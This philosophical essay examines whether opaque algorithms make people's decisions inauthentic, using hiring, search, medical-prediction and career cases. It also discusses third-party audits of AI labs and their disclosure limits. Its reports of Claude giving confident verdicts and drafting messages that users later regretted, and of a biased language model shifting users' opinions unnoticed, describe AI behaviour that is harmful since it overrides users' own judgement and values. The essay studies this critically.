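| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, by request, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the limits affected their conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

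The right to discuss these limits is valuable even if Transluce's report doesn't say that they affected its conclusions. Readers who believe Transluce would have said so can infer that they probably didn't. If OpenAI had forbidden such statements, readers could infer nothing from their absence.

METR has already used this right, disclosing in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full version, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, 4 December, asking for a confidential copy within a week.

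Readers who can't see the evidence have to decide how far to trust METR. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies provide access and free use of their models. It has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, METR can see a company's internal evidence only with the company's permission, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses.

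Someone who trusts METR can therefore take its word that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. But if Hallie's vendor built its filter on one of them, she would learn nothing from METR's review about whether the filter ranks résumés well or fairly. OpenAI's users can infer even less so far, because Transluce's six weeks begin only in early December. Transluce is meant to report on how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. If it finds that the tests miss a lot, users will have less reason to be reassured when OpenAI says a model passed them.

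## Authentic decisions and how an algorithm can undermine them

Suppose a certifier tells Hallie that the filter picks strong applicants. She has good reason to trust the certifier, and the certifier is right. Using the filter could still lead her to a decision that goes against her own values, for instance if it passes over equally strong applicants who took time off to raise children. Karlan calls such decisions inauthentic and thinks opaque algorithms make them more likely.

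Karlan takes his definition of authenticity from Brink's *Prudence and Authenticity* (2003), which requires acting on the ideals that a person "reflectively and sincerely accepts at the time of action". This rules out whims, values someone only professes, and values she has given up or does not hold yet. Karlan adds that the person must have explicit commitments that bear on the decision. Someone who chooses chocolate ice cream over vanilla goes against none of her ideals, but it would be odd to praise her for being true to herself.

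### Autonomy, prudence and moral rightness

An autonomous choice, as Karlan uses the term, is free of coercion and expresses a person's rational agency. In his hypothetical example, he believes in the academic life and dislikes what corporate lawyers do, but applies to law school for the money and prestige. Nobody forces him, so his choice is autonomous, but it is inauthentic. A choice can also be authentic but coerced. If Hallie's boss threatened to sack her unless she read all 250 applications, and she already thought she should, she would be acting on her ideals under coercion. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, instead treat authenticity and competence as the two conditions of autonomy, so on their view an inauthentic decision cannot be fully autonomous.

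Prudence, as traditionally understood, requires equal concern for every part of one's life. In an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years. He wants to give the land to the peasants but fears he will change his mind, so he signs a document that gives it away and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. He is acting on his present ideals, but prudence seems to require him to give some weight to what he will want later.

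To examine this conflict, Brink raised the definition that Karlan uses, but he did not settle on it. He argues in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2010) that a person lasts through time, so being true to herself means being true to all her reasonable ideals, including future ones. He adds that people can often avoid the conflict, because their present choices affect which ideals they will have. For example, the nobleman is less likely to become a contented landlord if he spends his twenties among socialists.

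Authentic decisions can be morally wrong. A manager who sincerely believes that only graduates of her old college deserve jobs is true to her ideals when she turns everyone else away. If she buys a filter without realising that it ignores colleges, her hiring will be fairer but less authentic.

### The vendor, the assistant and the indifferent manager

Karlan varies the hiring case to find out what makes a decision inauthentic. In one version, Hallie has doubts about the filter, but she can't question the program, and the vendor tells her its workings are a business secret. She is short of time, so she uses it anyway. In another, an assistant makes the first cut instead of a filter. Hallie notices that the chosen applicants have white-sounding names and degrees from elite private colleges. When she asks why, the assistant says they want to hire the "right kind of people". She is appalled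 and refuses to use the list.

Karlan uses this pair of cases to show that people can give reasons when asked, whereas many algorithms can't, and that this affects whether Hallie can act on her commitments. The contrast is real, but the cases exaggerate it. Hallie became suspicious of the assistant by looking at the list, and she could look at the filter's 15 names in the same way. The cases also differ in how candid people are, since the assistant answered honestly while the vendor kept a secret it could have shared. If the assistant had claimed to be choosing on grades alone, Hallie might have believed it and hired unfairly.

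Karlan does not discuss what to say about the vendor case if the filter happens to be fair. Hallie's decision would then match her ideals, but only by luck, since she went ahead despite her doubts. It seems generous to say that she was true to herself. Someone who sincerely cared about fairness would probably have read at least a few of the rejected résumés, so her haste is some evidence that she cares less than she thinks.

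In the last version, Hallie doesn't care about fairness and only wants someone competent. When the assistant talks about the right kind of people, she agrees and hires a person who does the job well. Her decision matches her values, but Karlan sees nothing good in it and takes this as evidence that authenticity has no independent value.

We can test Karlan's conclusion on the manager who favours her old college. When her new filter makes her decisions inauthentic, it is hard to find any way in which they have become worse. This supports Karlan when a person's ideals are bad. But authenticity might still be valuable in itself when the ideals are decent, just as someone could think that pleasure is good in itself except when people take it in cruelty. Brink's view fits this suggestion, since it asks people to be true only to their reasonable ideals.

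### A search that somebody paid for

Georgia is a graduate student in philosophy who is deciding whether to finish her dissertation or prepare for law school. She wants to see a wide and representative range of views first, so she searches Google. She doesn't know that a group of law schools has paid Google's parent company to favour articles that advise philosophy students to switch to law. Partly because of these articles, she starts studying for the entrance exam. Karlan thinks her decision is inauthentic even if every article is accurate, because she was committed to seeing a representative range of views and didn't.

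Now suppose nobody pays, and the search engine happens to show Georgia exactly the same articles because it predicts she will find them most useful. Karlan doesn't want to say that an ordinary search is as bad as a rigged one. But his definition doesn't distinguish the two, because Georgia has the same commitment, reads the same articles and makes the same choice in both cases. In a later passage he seems to count the unpaid search as a violation of authenticity too.

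One explanation of the difference is that the law schools wronged Georgia by secretly steering her, which would give her a complaint against them without making her decision any less her own. *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (Hyun, 1999) connects manipulation with authenticity by defining authentic values as those with no manipulation in their causal history. However, the law schools changed what Georgia read, not what she valued, so Hyun's condition would apply to her case only if it also covered decisions.

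Georgia may instead have been committed to something more specific, a search that nobody had rigged. The paid search would then violate her commitment and the unpaid one would not. This is plausible, since people who want a range of views usually also object to someone secretly choosing it for them. But the verdict would then depend on exactly how we describe her commitment, and she may never have spelled it out.

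### Four conditions

Karlan expects inauthentic decisions when four conditions all hold: the problem is complex, the algorithm gives a moderate amount of help, it is highly opaque, and the user knows little about the technology. The original hiring case easily meets most of them. Hallie has more applications than she can read, can't see how the filter chose, and hasn't seen any fairness audit results. Judging one résumé is not especially complex, but judging 250 is a lot of work. Karlan accepts that, in practice, complexity may matter mainly because it makes people rely more on algorithms.

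It is less clear that the filter's help is moderate. Karlan calls help moderate when the algorithm is crucial but the decision is still up to the person. Someone who only asks friends or reads books isn't using an algorithm. At the other extreme, when a trading program makes hundreds of trades a second, it is doubtful that its supervisor has decided anything, so the question of authenticity hardly arises. Hallie is between these extremes when she chooses among the 15. But for the 235 people she never considered, the filter did almost all the deciding, and they are the people it may have treated unfairly. Her decision to use the filter doesn't show that she decided about them, since the supervisor may have decided to use the trading program too.

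Opacity and ignorance make it harder for Hallie to notice a conflict between the filter and her values, but they don't make the filter less fair. Suppose half of all filters conflict with her values, she misses 90% of the conflicts, and she never knowingly uses a conflicting filter. If she considers using a filter picked at random, the chance that she makes an unfair decision with it is 45%. If she learned enough to notice half of the conflicts, the chance would fall to 25%. But if only one filter in ten conflicted with her values, the chance would be 9% even if she learned nothing. The risk therefore depends heavily on how often such algorithms conflict with values like hers, but the four conditions don't include this frequency.

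### Life plans and self-understanding

Some philosophers connect authenticity with self-fulfilment. On this view, an authentic person "develops her life on the basis of what is valuable to her", as Marina Oshana puts it, and a decision is authentic if it fits the person's life plan. If Georgia would find fulfilment in a quiet life of thought, a search that leads her into law undermines her authenticity, whether or not anyone paid for the results.

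The life-plan view also makes Hallie's case less important, because many people do their jobs to pay the bills and don't build their lives around them. Karlan reports that several readers found the hiring case less clearly about authenticity than the career case, and says this would be a reason to prefer the life-plan view. But he thinks the cases belong together. The life-plan view seems better suited to judging whole lives than single decisions, since Hallie can betray a principle in one decision without altering the course of her life.

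Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, combines volitional alignment and self-understanding in an account of authentic decisions. Volitional alignment, an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, concerns people's desires about which desires to have. Someone who wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't is out of alignment if she smokes it. Self-understanding may also be needed. For example, a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents may need to realise that she does not endorse this motive before she can act on her wish to be a painter.

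Brown argues that the recommender systems on social media undermine alignment because they infer what people want from what they do. A user who watches a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it or looked away. Brown quotes a simplified ranking formula in which the chance that a user will share a post counts ten times as much as the chance that he will like it, and no term represents whether he wants to want such posts. Brown also cites an experiment in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and kept using those limits for weeks, although nobody paid them to. This suggests that many people use their phones more than they would like, though it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from recommendations.

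Brown says volitional alignment is closely related to the definition Karlan uses, but the two can give different results. Hallie wants to hire fairly, endorses that desire and acts on it. Unlike the smoker, she has no conflict within her will, because her mistake is about the filter. Volitional alignment alone therefore gives no reason to call her decision inauthentic.

The opposite happens in Brown's example of Farah, a progressive Muslim from a conservative family. Social media keeps showing her posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes from this that she behaves like one, and limits contact with her relatives to live up to her progressive ideals. But she may be seeing the posts only because she lives in a part of London with a large Muslim population. Farah has acted on ideals she sincerely accepts, so her decision may well be authentic by Karlan's definition. On Brown's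 account, the decision is flawed because she is trying to overcome a trait she may not have.

This problem may not be a lack of authenticity. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Authenticity and Self-Knowledge*, consider four kinds of authenticity, including Frankfurt's, and argue that we can't explain why self-knowledge is valuable by appealing to the value of any of them. They think the value of one kind, spontaneity, conflicts with the value of self-knowledge. Brown could answer that people need to know what they want before they can act on it, but that would only show that self-knowledge is useful for being authentic, not that it is part of being authentic.

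Buijsman and colleagues raise a different objection, that Karlan's definition takes a person's present values for granted. Suppose Hallie uses the filter for three years and gradually comes to share its low opinion of career breaks. Her decisions now match her values, but only because the filter changed those values. Buijsman and colleagues think a change of values is authentic only if the person could become aware of it and judge whether it fits who she is.

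In one experiment, people wrote about social media with the help of a biased language model. They tended to adopt its bias, even when asked afterwards for their own opinion. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing view, and 30% when it didn't. This shows that a model can shift opinions without people noticing, but an opinion about social media is not a core value, and we don't yet know whether years of use would change someone's idea of fairness.

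### The faulty thermometer

Ordinary mistakes also pose a problem for Karlan's definition. A doctor might be committed to never sending anyone home with a dangerous fever, but have a faulty thermometer that shows 37°C for a patient whose temperature is 40°C. If she sends him home, her decision goes against her commitment, and she has made it by relying on a device whose workings she can't see. If this makes the decision inauthentic, "inauthentic" seems to mean only that she failed to achieve an aim. If it doesn't, we need to know how Hallie's case is different.

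Karlan seems bound to call the doctor's decision inauthentic, because he says so about a very similar one. Dahlia, another doctor, has an unconscious patient and no way to reach the family. She is deeply committed to respecting patients' wishes, so she consults a program that predicts them, and it predicts that this patient would want aggressive treatment. Dahlia gives the treatment and saves the patient's life, but the patient wakes up and says she would rather not have had it. Karlan concludes that Dahlia's decision was inauthentic even though she did her best with what she knew, because it would be reasonable for her to regret acting against her commitment.

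But the doctor with the thermometer would feel the same regret. Brink distinguishes objective reasons, which depend on the facts, from subjective reasons, which depend on what a person believes or could reasonably believe. He notes that people use objective reasons to learn from past failures, even blameless ones. Regret like Dahlia's can therefore follow any failure and does not show a failure of authenticity.

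One could reply that people can usually tell when an ordinary instrument has failed. Buijsman and colleagues observe that radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing will spoil a scan, whereas most AI systems give no such warning. The difference is important in practice, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the thermometer in the example gave no warning either.

A better reply is that the two devices contribute different things to the decision. The thermometer supplies a fact, to which the doctor applies her own standard, whereas Hallie's filter applies a standard in her place by settling which qualities count for or against an applicant. That standard can conflict with Hallie's values, while a thermometer can't conflict with the doctor's. On this view, a decision is inauthentic when it rests on a standard that the person would reject in light of her ideals, and turning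 out badly by those ideals is not enough to make it so.

Suppose the filter leaves out a strong applicant because her file was damaged and the last page was unreadable. Hallie has missed someone good, but not for a reason that conflicts with her values. Now suppose the filter leaves out the same applicant because she spent two years caring for her father. The shortlist is the same in both cases, but in the second, Hallie has turned someone away for a reason she rejects.

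This account can also distinguish Georgia's two searches. Both return the same articles, but the first does so because they serve the law schools, and the second because the search engine predicted that she would find them useful. She would reject the first standard and might well accept the second, though she might reject that too if "useful" meant only that she was likely to click.

There is some evidence that people see a similar difference between facts and values. Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, had about 900 people in the United States read a short story in which Eleanor asks a friend either whether eating meat is wrong or how to cook it. She then either takes the friend's word or looks into the question herself, and reaches the same conclusion both ways. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that she was being true to herself.

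| Eleanor's question | Takes her friend's word | Looks into it herself |
|---|---|---|
| Whether eating meat is wrong | 3.59 | 5.09 |
| How to cook meat | 4.85 | 5.60 |

Taking the friend's word lowered the average rating by 1.50 points on the moral question and by 0.75 on the cooking question. Only the moral question's average fell below the midpoint of 4. These ratings show what people associate with being true to oneself, which may not be what authenticity is. Brick also used only one pair of questions. In addition, Eleanor knew she was letting her friend answer a moral question, whereas Hallie may think her filter only finds facts.

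The reply creates a problem for Karlan because it changes the verdict on Dahlia. Her program was supposed to tell her a fact, what her patient wanted, and she applied her own standard to the answer. That makes her case like the thermometer case, so her decision was a sad mistake but not inauthentic. The line between facts and standards can also be blurred. If all a thermometer does is light up red above 38°C, its maker has decided which temperatures are worth worrying about, and a doctor might disagree.

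Whether a device's failure makes a decision inauthentic also depends on the person's commitments. Hallie's commitment to fairness partly limits which facts may count against an applicant, so a filter that counts other facts against applicants directly violates it. If she cared only about hiring someone competent, any standard that reliably found competent people would suit her, and the filter could fail her only as the thermometer failed the doctor.

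## How much a person must know to decide authentically

A person who cannot see inside an algorithm may still be able to avoid acting on standards she rejects. Karlan argues that second-order knowledge, knowledge of an algorithm's inputs, outputs and effects, is often enough. If Hallie had known how badly some résumé filters do in fairness audits, she could have avoided the filter or treated its shortlist with caution. If Georgia had known that Google's ranking is secret and open to manipulation, she might have searched more widely. Both needed to know only a few general facts, such as that developers train most algorithms on biased data and that algorithms can also develop biases of their own.

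His argument has roughly four steps:

1. A decision is authentic if it accords with the values the decider accepts on reflection.
2. Second-order knowledge often shows that an algorithm is likely to conflict with those values.
3. Someone who suspects a conflict can discount the output, supplement it with other information or refuse to use it.
4. Doing one of these things often brings the decision into line with her values.

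Karlan claims only that this works in many cases, and he accepts that second-order knowledge isn't enough to fully verify that an algorithm matches a person's values.

The argument works well for Georgia. She can ask a few philosophers and lawyers about their jobs, and she doesn't need to know which articles the law schools paid for. Even if nobody rigged her search, the extra conversations take little effort and give her the range of views she wanted.

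### A warning without directions

Hallie has a harder problem. Once she learns that résumé filters are often biased, she has reason to doubt her shortlist, but she still doesn't know which of the 235 rejected applicants to reconsider. Suppose the filter unfairly rejected ten of them. If she reads 20 of the rejected résumés at random, she has about a 40% chance of finding none of the ten. Reading all 235 at five minutes each would take her nearly 20 hours.

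A specific warning would help her much more. If she learns that filters like hers mark people down for career breaks, and 30 of the rejected applicants have had one, she can read those 30 résumés in two and a half hours. She will then have seen everyone the filter could have rejected for that reason. She can't work out what to look for just from knowing that developers train most algorithms on biased data. She also can't use that fact to choose between two filters, since it is probably true of both.

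If Hallie refuses to use any filter, someone has to read the applications. Karlan mentions studies in which employers responded more often to résumés with male, white-sounding names than to identical résumés with other names. Hallie may share this bias without realising it. If her filter is fair, giving it up could make her hiring less fair, and so less authentic. To decide whether to refuse the filter, she needs to know how it compares with whatever would replace it.

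Learning about filters may also reveal a conflict among Hallie's values. In a footnote, Karlan imagines that Hallie wants a fair search but also thinks that past success at a company is a good guide to future success. If the company has mostly hired one kind of person, she can't fully act on both commitments, and she can't learn from any fact about the filter which one matters more to her.

### Predicting what a patient would want

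Dahlia, the doctor, consulted a program about her unconscious patient's wishes. Researchers have measured how such a program, called a patient preference predictor, compares with the human alternative in cases like hers. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They suggested asking large numbers of people which treatments they would want in various imagined situations. A statistical model could then use a patient's age, religion and other characteristics to estimate what that patient would want.

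Critics objected that a prediction from group averages does not respect the patient as an individual. In reply, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a language model further trained on material from the patient's life, such as emails and social media posts (*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, 2024). They had not completed a detailed prototype by April 2026 (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, 2026).

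*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) tested simpler models, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The best model was right 70.6% of the time. About 800 participants had partners who also took part, and the partners were right about 58% of the time, according to the podcast Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*. The model's advantage over relatives in general may be smaller, because other studies typically put relatives' accuracy closer to the model's.

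Language models have reached similar accuracy on other medical choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports that GPT-4 predicted people's choices between treatments with 70.5% accuracy after seeing a sample of their other choices. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers from a person to 64% with ten, then levelled off as more were added.

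*I Wish I Knew* cites research suggesting that talking to the patient about such decisions makes relatives less likely to say they don't know, without making their predictions much more accurate. Relatives may also put their own values in place of the patient's. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a study in which relatives' own values seemed to affect what they recommended for people with dementia. About 30% of patients also change their treatment preferences in unexpected ways, according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

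Suppose Dahlia has heard that algorithms are often biased, so she ignores the predictor and asks the patient's partner. If the Swiss figures held for her patients, she would go against the wishes of about 42 in every 100, instead of about 29 with the predictor. On Karlan's account, her caution would make more of her decisions inauthentic. The Swiss participants were answering a survey, so the figures may differ in real emergencies. But Dahlia would need figures like these, not just a general warning about bias, to know whether her caution was helping.

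Knowing the error rates also lets her use a prediction while still acting on her own values, even if she doesn't know how the program works. She might think that letting a patient die who wanted to live is four times as bad as reviving one who didn't. She should then withhold resuscitation only if the chance that the patient would refuse it is above 80%. If the program predicts a refusal, and such predictions are right 70% of the time, she should resuscitate anyway.

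Knowledge of the inputs can matter just as much. In the Swiss study, basic facts such as age and sex predicted people's wishes better than their medical history or stated values did, according to Code & Cure. If Dahlia is committed to deciding based on what her patient cared about, relying on a prediction from age and sex goes against that commitment, even when the prediction is correct. She can discover this just by asking what information the program uses.

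A personalised predictor might give Dahlia evidence she could check herself. In an example that Earp and colleagues quote, a program points to a 1990 email in which a patient called John wrote about a friend's father who could not communicate after a stroke. John said he would never want to be kept alive in that state. Dahlia could read the email and judge whether it applies to John's present condition and whether he might have changed his mind since.

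### What Dahlia knew and what was true

Karlan counts Dahlia's decision as inauthentic because the prediction was wrong, even though she did her best. He therefore rejects the view that a decision is authentic if, as far as the person can tell, it fits her values. He also mentions a stricter view, on which a person must know that her action accords with her values. He worries that, on this view, people with poor information might never be able to decide authentically.

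These views disagree about Dahlia, and they also have different implications for how useful second-order knowledge is.

| What an authentic decision must do | Dahlia's decision | What second-order knowledge can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fit her values as far as she can tell | Authentic | Change what she can reasonably do |
| Fit her values in fact | Inauthentic | Raise the chance of a fit |
| Fit her values in fact, and she knows it | Inauthentic | Help, but seldom be enough |

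If a decision only has to fit a person's values as far as she can tell, Hallie may not have needed second-order knowledge. On that view, a manager who has never heard of biased filters and does her best is already deciding authentically, and learning about the bias only adds a way for her to fail. Karlan's remedy makes most sense if the decision actually has to fit the person's values, but then the remedy can't guarantee an authentic decision. A doctor who knew all the error rates of the best Swiss model and followed every prediction would still go against the wishes of about 29 patients in 100.

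Relying on the facts alone also has the odd result that a doctor who tossed a coin and happened to choose what her patient wanted would have decided authentically, even though she had not tried to find out what the patient wanted. It seems better to judge separately whether a person decided in a way that was true to her ideals and whether the result matched them. Dahlia decided in the right way but got the wrong result, while the doctor got the right result without deciding in the right way.

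Dahlia's decision was arguably still authentic, as the comparison with the faulty thermometer suggested, because she applied her own standard and was wrong only about a fact. This argument doesn't help Hallie much, because her filter may, without her knowing, apply a standard she rejects. Second-order knowledge makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

### Choosing a life by numbers

Georgia might skip the search and ask an AI which career would suit her best. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks something would be missing from this decision however much Georgia knew about the AI. In *Uncomfortable Decisions*, Bloom and Paul discuss an economist with a tempting job offer. She could let an AI predict which job would make her happier and accept or decline the offer for her. Or she could ask it for the numbers and decide for herself. Both authors think people want to make the final choice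 themselves, but disagree about whether doing so is enough.

Paul thinks an authentic choice of this kind also requires the economist to imagine what each life would be like for her. Paul's idea of authenticity is more specific than the one Karlan uses. Paul's main argument is that a career changes what a person cares about. Suppose an AI predicts that someone would rate her happiness at +4 as a dentist and +2 as a pianist. By the time she gives the higher rating, she will have a dentist's preferences. So the higher rating may show that her work has replaced her current preferences rather than satisfied them.

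The psychologist Paul Bloom replies that people want meaning and purpose as well as happiness, but that an AI could predict those too. For example, some evidence suggests that parents have less pleasant experiences than other people but more meaningful lives. He also points out that people come to prefer whatever they have chosen, even between two identical cookies. If preferences shift after every choice, the shift doesn't show that people want to imagine their future selves before deciding.

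The comparison with cookies doesn't fully answer Paul, because picking a cookie doesn't change what someone wants from life. But she has also argued that people without children can't fully imagine having them, so imagination seems to fail for some of the choices where she thinks it matters most.

Georgia could ask the AI about lawyers' lives instead of her own future happiness. She could ask how much of the day they spend reading and arguing, whom they mostly work for and how often they see their friends. She could then judge the answers by her current values, without relying on the ratings of a future self with different values. The answers might still leave out something about being a lawyer that she could understand only by being one. Seeing every step of the AI's calculations wouldn't give her that understanding.

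### Abstaining and learning

Karlan recommends using algorithms sparingly, teaching people about them and making them easier to interpret. He thinks people need all three. With an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read, Hallie could see what counts against an applicant before she relies on a shortlist. But many companies keep their models secret.

Abstaining makes most sense when an algorithm adds little. Karlan asks why Georgia would settle her whole career after a quick search when she could talk to friends and family. Dahlia can't abstain so easily, since she has no other way to learn what her patient wants. Karlan also doesn't think authenticity should always come first. If a program in a car avoids hitting a pedestrian, saving a life matters more than whether the driver decided authentically.

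People can also use an output as a starting point. In another of his examples, a doctor lets an opaque program suggest a diagnosis and then runs her own tests before she accepts it. This is sensible when the user can test the algorithm's suggestions, but it is less useful when the algorithm's main effect is to leave things out. Hallie can interview everyone on her shortlist carefully and still learn nothing about the people who aren't on it.

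Karlan thinks that anyone who ought to protect her own agency also ought to learn about the algorithms behind her decisions. This would be demanding if it applied to every search engine, map and film recommender a person uses in a day. It is more reasonable for Hallie, whose choice of filter affects 250 people and who has only one vendor to question. The earlier example of career breaks suggests that she should spend more time asking which features lower an applicant's score than learning how algorithms work in general.

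### Advice that people regretted

The cases so far are imaginary, but there is now some evidence about how often people act against their values on an AI's advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could lead users to believe false things, to make value judgements that weren't really their own, or to act against their values. Several of the researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic.

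To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One Claude model filtered out those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one rated the rest for each kind of risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret. In a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a fairly loose standard, because it would accept a "moderate" from the model where a person chose "mild".

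| What the researchers found | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs that a user had made a value judgement that was not their own | None found | – |

Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Typically, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude gave a confident verdict instead of helping them work out what they valued. Users seldom objected to these verdicts.

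A decision can carry this kind of risk and still be authentic, since someone who asks for a verdict on her partner may get one she would have reached anyway. The clearest evidence of inauthentic decisions comes from people who sent messages Claude had drafted, often to partners or relatives, and then regretted it. The researchers' summaries, which paraphrase users to protect their privacy, include remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

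The true rate of such cases is probably higher than 1 in 5,600, because the researchers could only count people who expressed regret in the same conversation. They would miss someone who regretted a message a week later or told a friend instead. Changed values would be even harder to detect. If Claude persuaded a user to adopt a value judgement she would once have rejected, she might never regret it, so the absence of such cases in the data is weak evidence that they don't happen.

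Unlike Hallie, who could not see whom the filter had unfairly rejected, these users could read every word of a message before they sent it. More knowledge of how Claude works, or of its typical outputs, might have made them more careful, but they already knew enough to notice that a message didn't sound like them. They seem to have lacked the time or the inclination to ask whether they meant what it said.

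User ratings are a poor way to find these problems. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs were also rated better than average, while those in which users seemed to have acted against their values were rated much worse. People seem to rate the advice lower when they notice the harm, but they often don't notice it.

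The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because Claude had changed, because people had become more willing to confide in it, or because different people were leaving ratings.

### Values that fade or change

Relying on an algorithm for a long time could also affect the values that a decision is supposed to match. The earlier worry was that Hallie might gradually come to count career breaks against applicants, as her filter does. Karlan raises the further possibility that she might stop having any view of her own. After ten years with the filter, she might be unable to say what makes an applicant strong, except that the filter picks strong ones. Her decisions could then no longer conflict with her values about applicants, because she would have none, but they still would not be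 authentic, since Karlan thinks authenticity requires explicit commitments that bear on the decision.

Losing a skill is not always a loss of this kind. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who use GPS may forget how to navigate by the stars but can still go where they want. Likewise, Hallie might become slower at reading résumés without caring any less about fairness. The loss matters more if reading résumés is how she notices what she cares about, for instance when an unusual career makes her question what she has been looking for.

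The study can't show how common this is, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately and didn't follow users over time. They suspect that small effects build up. Someone who acts on a value that isn't hers may end up in a job or a relationship that reflects it, and her later choices will start from there.

Using an AI can also help people work out what they value. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make medical decisions for them if they became unable to make their own. Over five rounds of imagined scenarios, nine of them revised at least one stated preference. One participant drastically changed the settings for pain and cost after a scenario, explaining that resuscitation would be a "burdensome life-prolonging measure". The participant had thought about a particular situation and could give a reason for the change, so it doesn't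 look like erosion.

Hallie could apply the same test to herself. Before using the filter, she could write down what she thinks should count against an applicant. Every year after that, she could grade a few résumés without the filter. If she has become harsher about career breaks, she can ask why. She may have learned something about the job that justifies the change. But if the only reason she can find is that the filter always marks down people with career breaks, she should distrust the change.

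## Finding a conflict of values from outside

Hallie can grade résumés without the filter to check whether her own standards have changed. She needs to know what the filter favours to check whether it originally matched those standards. Her vendor might reply that the filter has nothing to do with values, because it only predicts who will do well in the job.

### Where values enter a prediction

Before a program can predict who will do well, somebody has to decide what "doing well" means. The vendor could train the filter to predict managers' ratings, sales figures or whether people stay for two years, and each choice could produce a different shortlist. If parents of young children tend to leave sooner, a filter trained to predict who stays will rank them lower, however good their work is.

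The data and the cut-off involve choices too. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, imagine an American state that abolishes its minimum driving age. Applicants must instead pass a driving test and get a low enough score from a program that predicts accidents. Accidents are rare, so the developers use speeding violations as a substitute. Their data include nobody under 16, although under-16s can now apply. Neighbourhood and wealth predict risk well, so a careful teenager can be refused a licence because of where she lives. Even with more accurate predictions, the state would still have to decide whether that is acceptable and how much risk is too much.

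Wang and colleagues conclude that decisions about individuals based on such predictions are illegitimate unless the developers can justify them. This may be too strict, because the alternatives also involve value judgements. Wang and colleagues accept that officials who write rules by hand often leave their goals vague. A program's target is at least specific enough for critics to challenge.

The cut-off should depend on how bad each kind of error is, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on every probability. Suppose 20 of Hallie's applicants each have a 20% chance of being strong, so about four are. She can phone all 20 or none. She thinks overlooking a strong applicant is nine times as bad as a wasted call. Omar, a manager at another company with the same 20 applicants, thinks it is only twice as bad.

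| | Cost of phoning all 20 | Cost of phoning none |
|---|---|---|
| Hallie | 16 wasted calls = 16 | 4 overlooked × 9 = 36 |
| Omar | 16 wasted calls = 16 | 4 overlooked × 2 = 8 |

Hallie should phone these applicants and Omar shouldn't. With a loss of 1 and a gain of 9, the earlier break-even formula puts Hallie's cut-off at a 10% chance of being strong, while Omar's is about 33%. If the vendor sets the cut-off at 33%, the filter suits Omar, but Hallie misses about four strong applicants. She could correct this if the filter showed her the probabilities, but not if it only gave her a list of names.

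### Three strengths of match

How closely an algorithm has to match a person's values depends on what she wants from it. For some purposes, a match in outcomes is enough, meaning the results are good by her standards. A driver who only wants to get home quickly doesn't mind if her map app picks a different route than she would have, as long as it is just as fast.

A match in choices is stronger, because it requires the algorithm to choose as the person would on reflection, for every input it could receive. Hallie needs something close to this wherever fairness is at stake, because she wants to be fair to each applicant. Good results on average don't help a woman whom the filter rejected for taking time off to care for her father. People also need a match in choices when nobody will review an algorithm's outputs before they take effect.

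A match in reasons requires the algorithm to make the same choices as the person, for reasons the person shares. Georgia's two searches returned the same articles, but in one, the law schools had paid for the ranking. If she objects to secret steering, identical results are not enough. Hallie needs a match in reasons if she wants to give rejected applicants an honest explanation. It would also help her predict what the filter will do with a new kind of input, such as video interviews, for which she has no past choices to compare.

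If the filter made the same choice as Hallie on every possible résumé, including pairs that differed only in a career break, it could not be marking people down for career breaks unless she did too. A complete match would therefore rule out many bad reasons for the filter's choices. But Hallie can see only a tiny fraction of the possible résumés.

### A health programme that predicted cost

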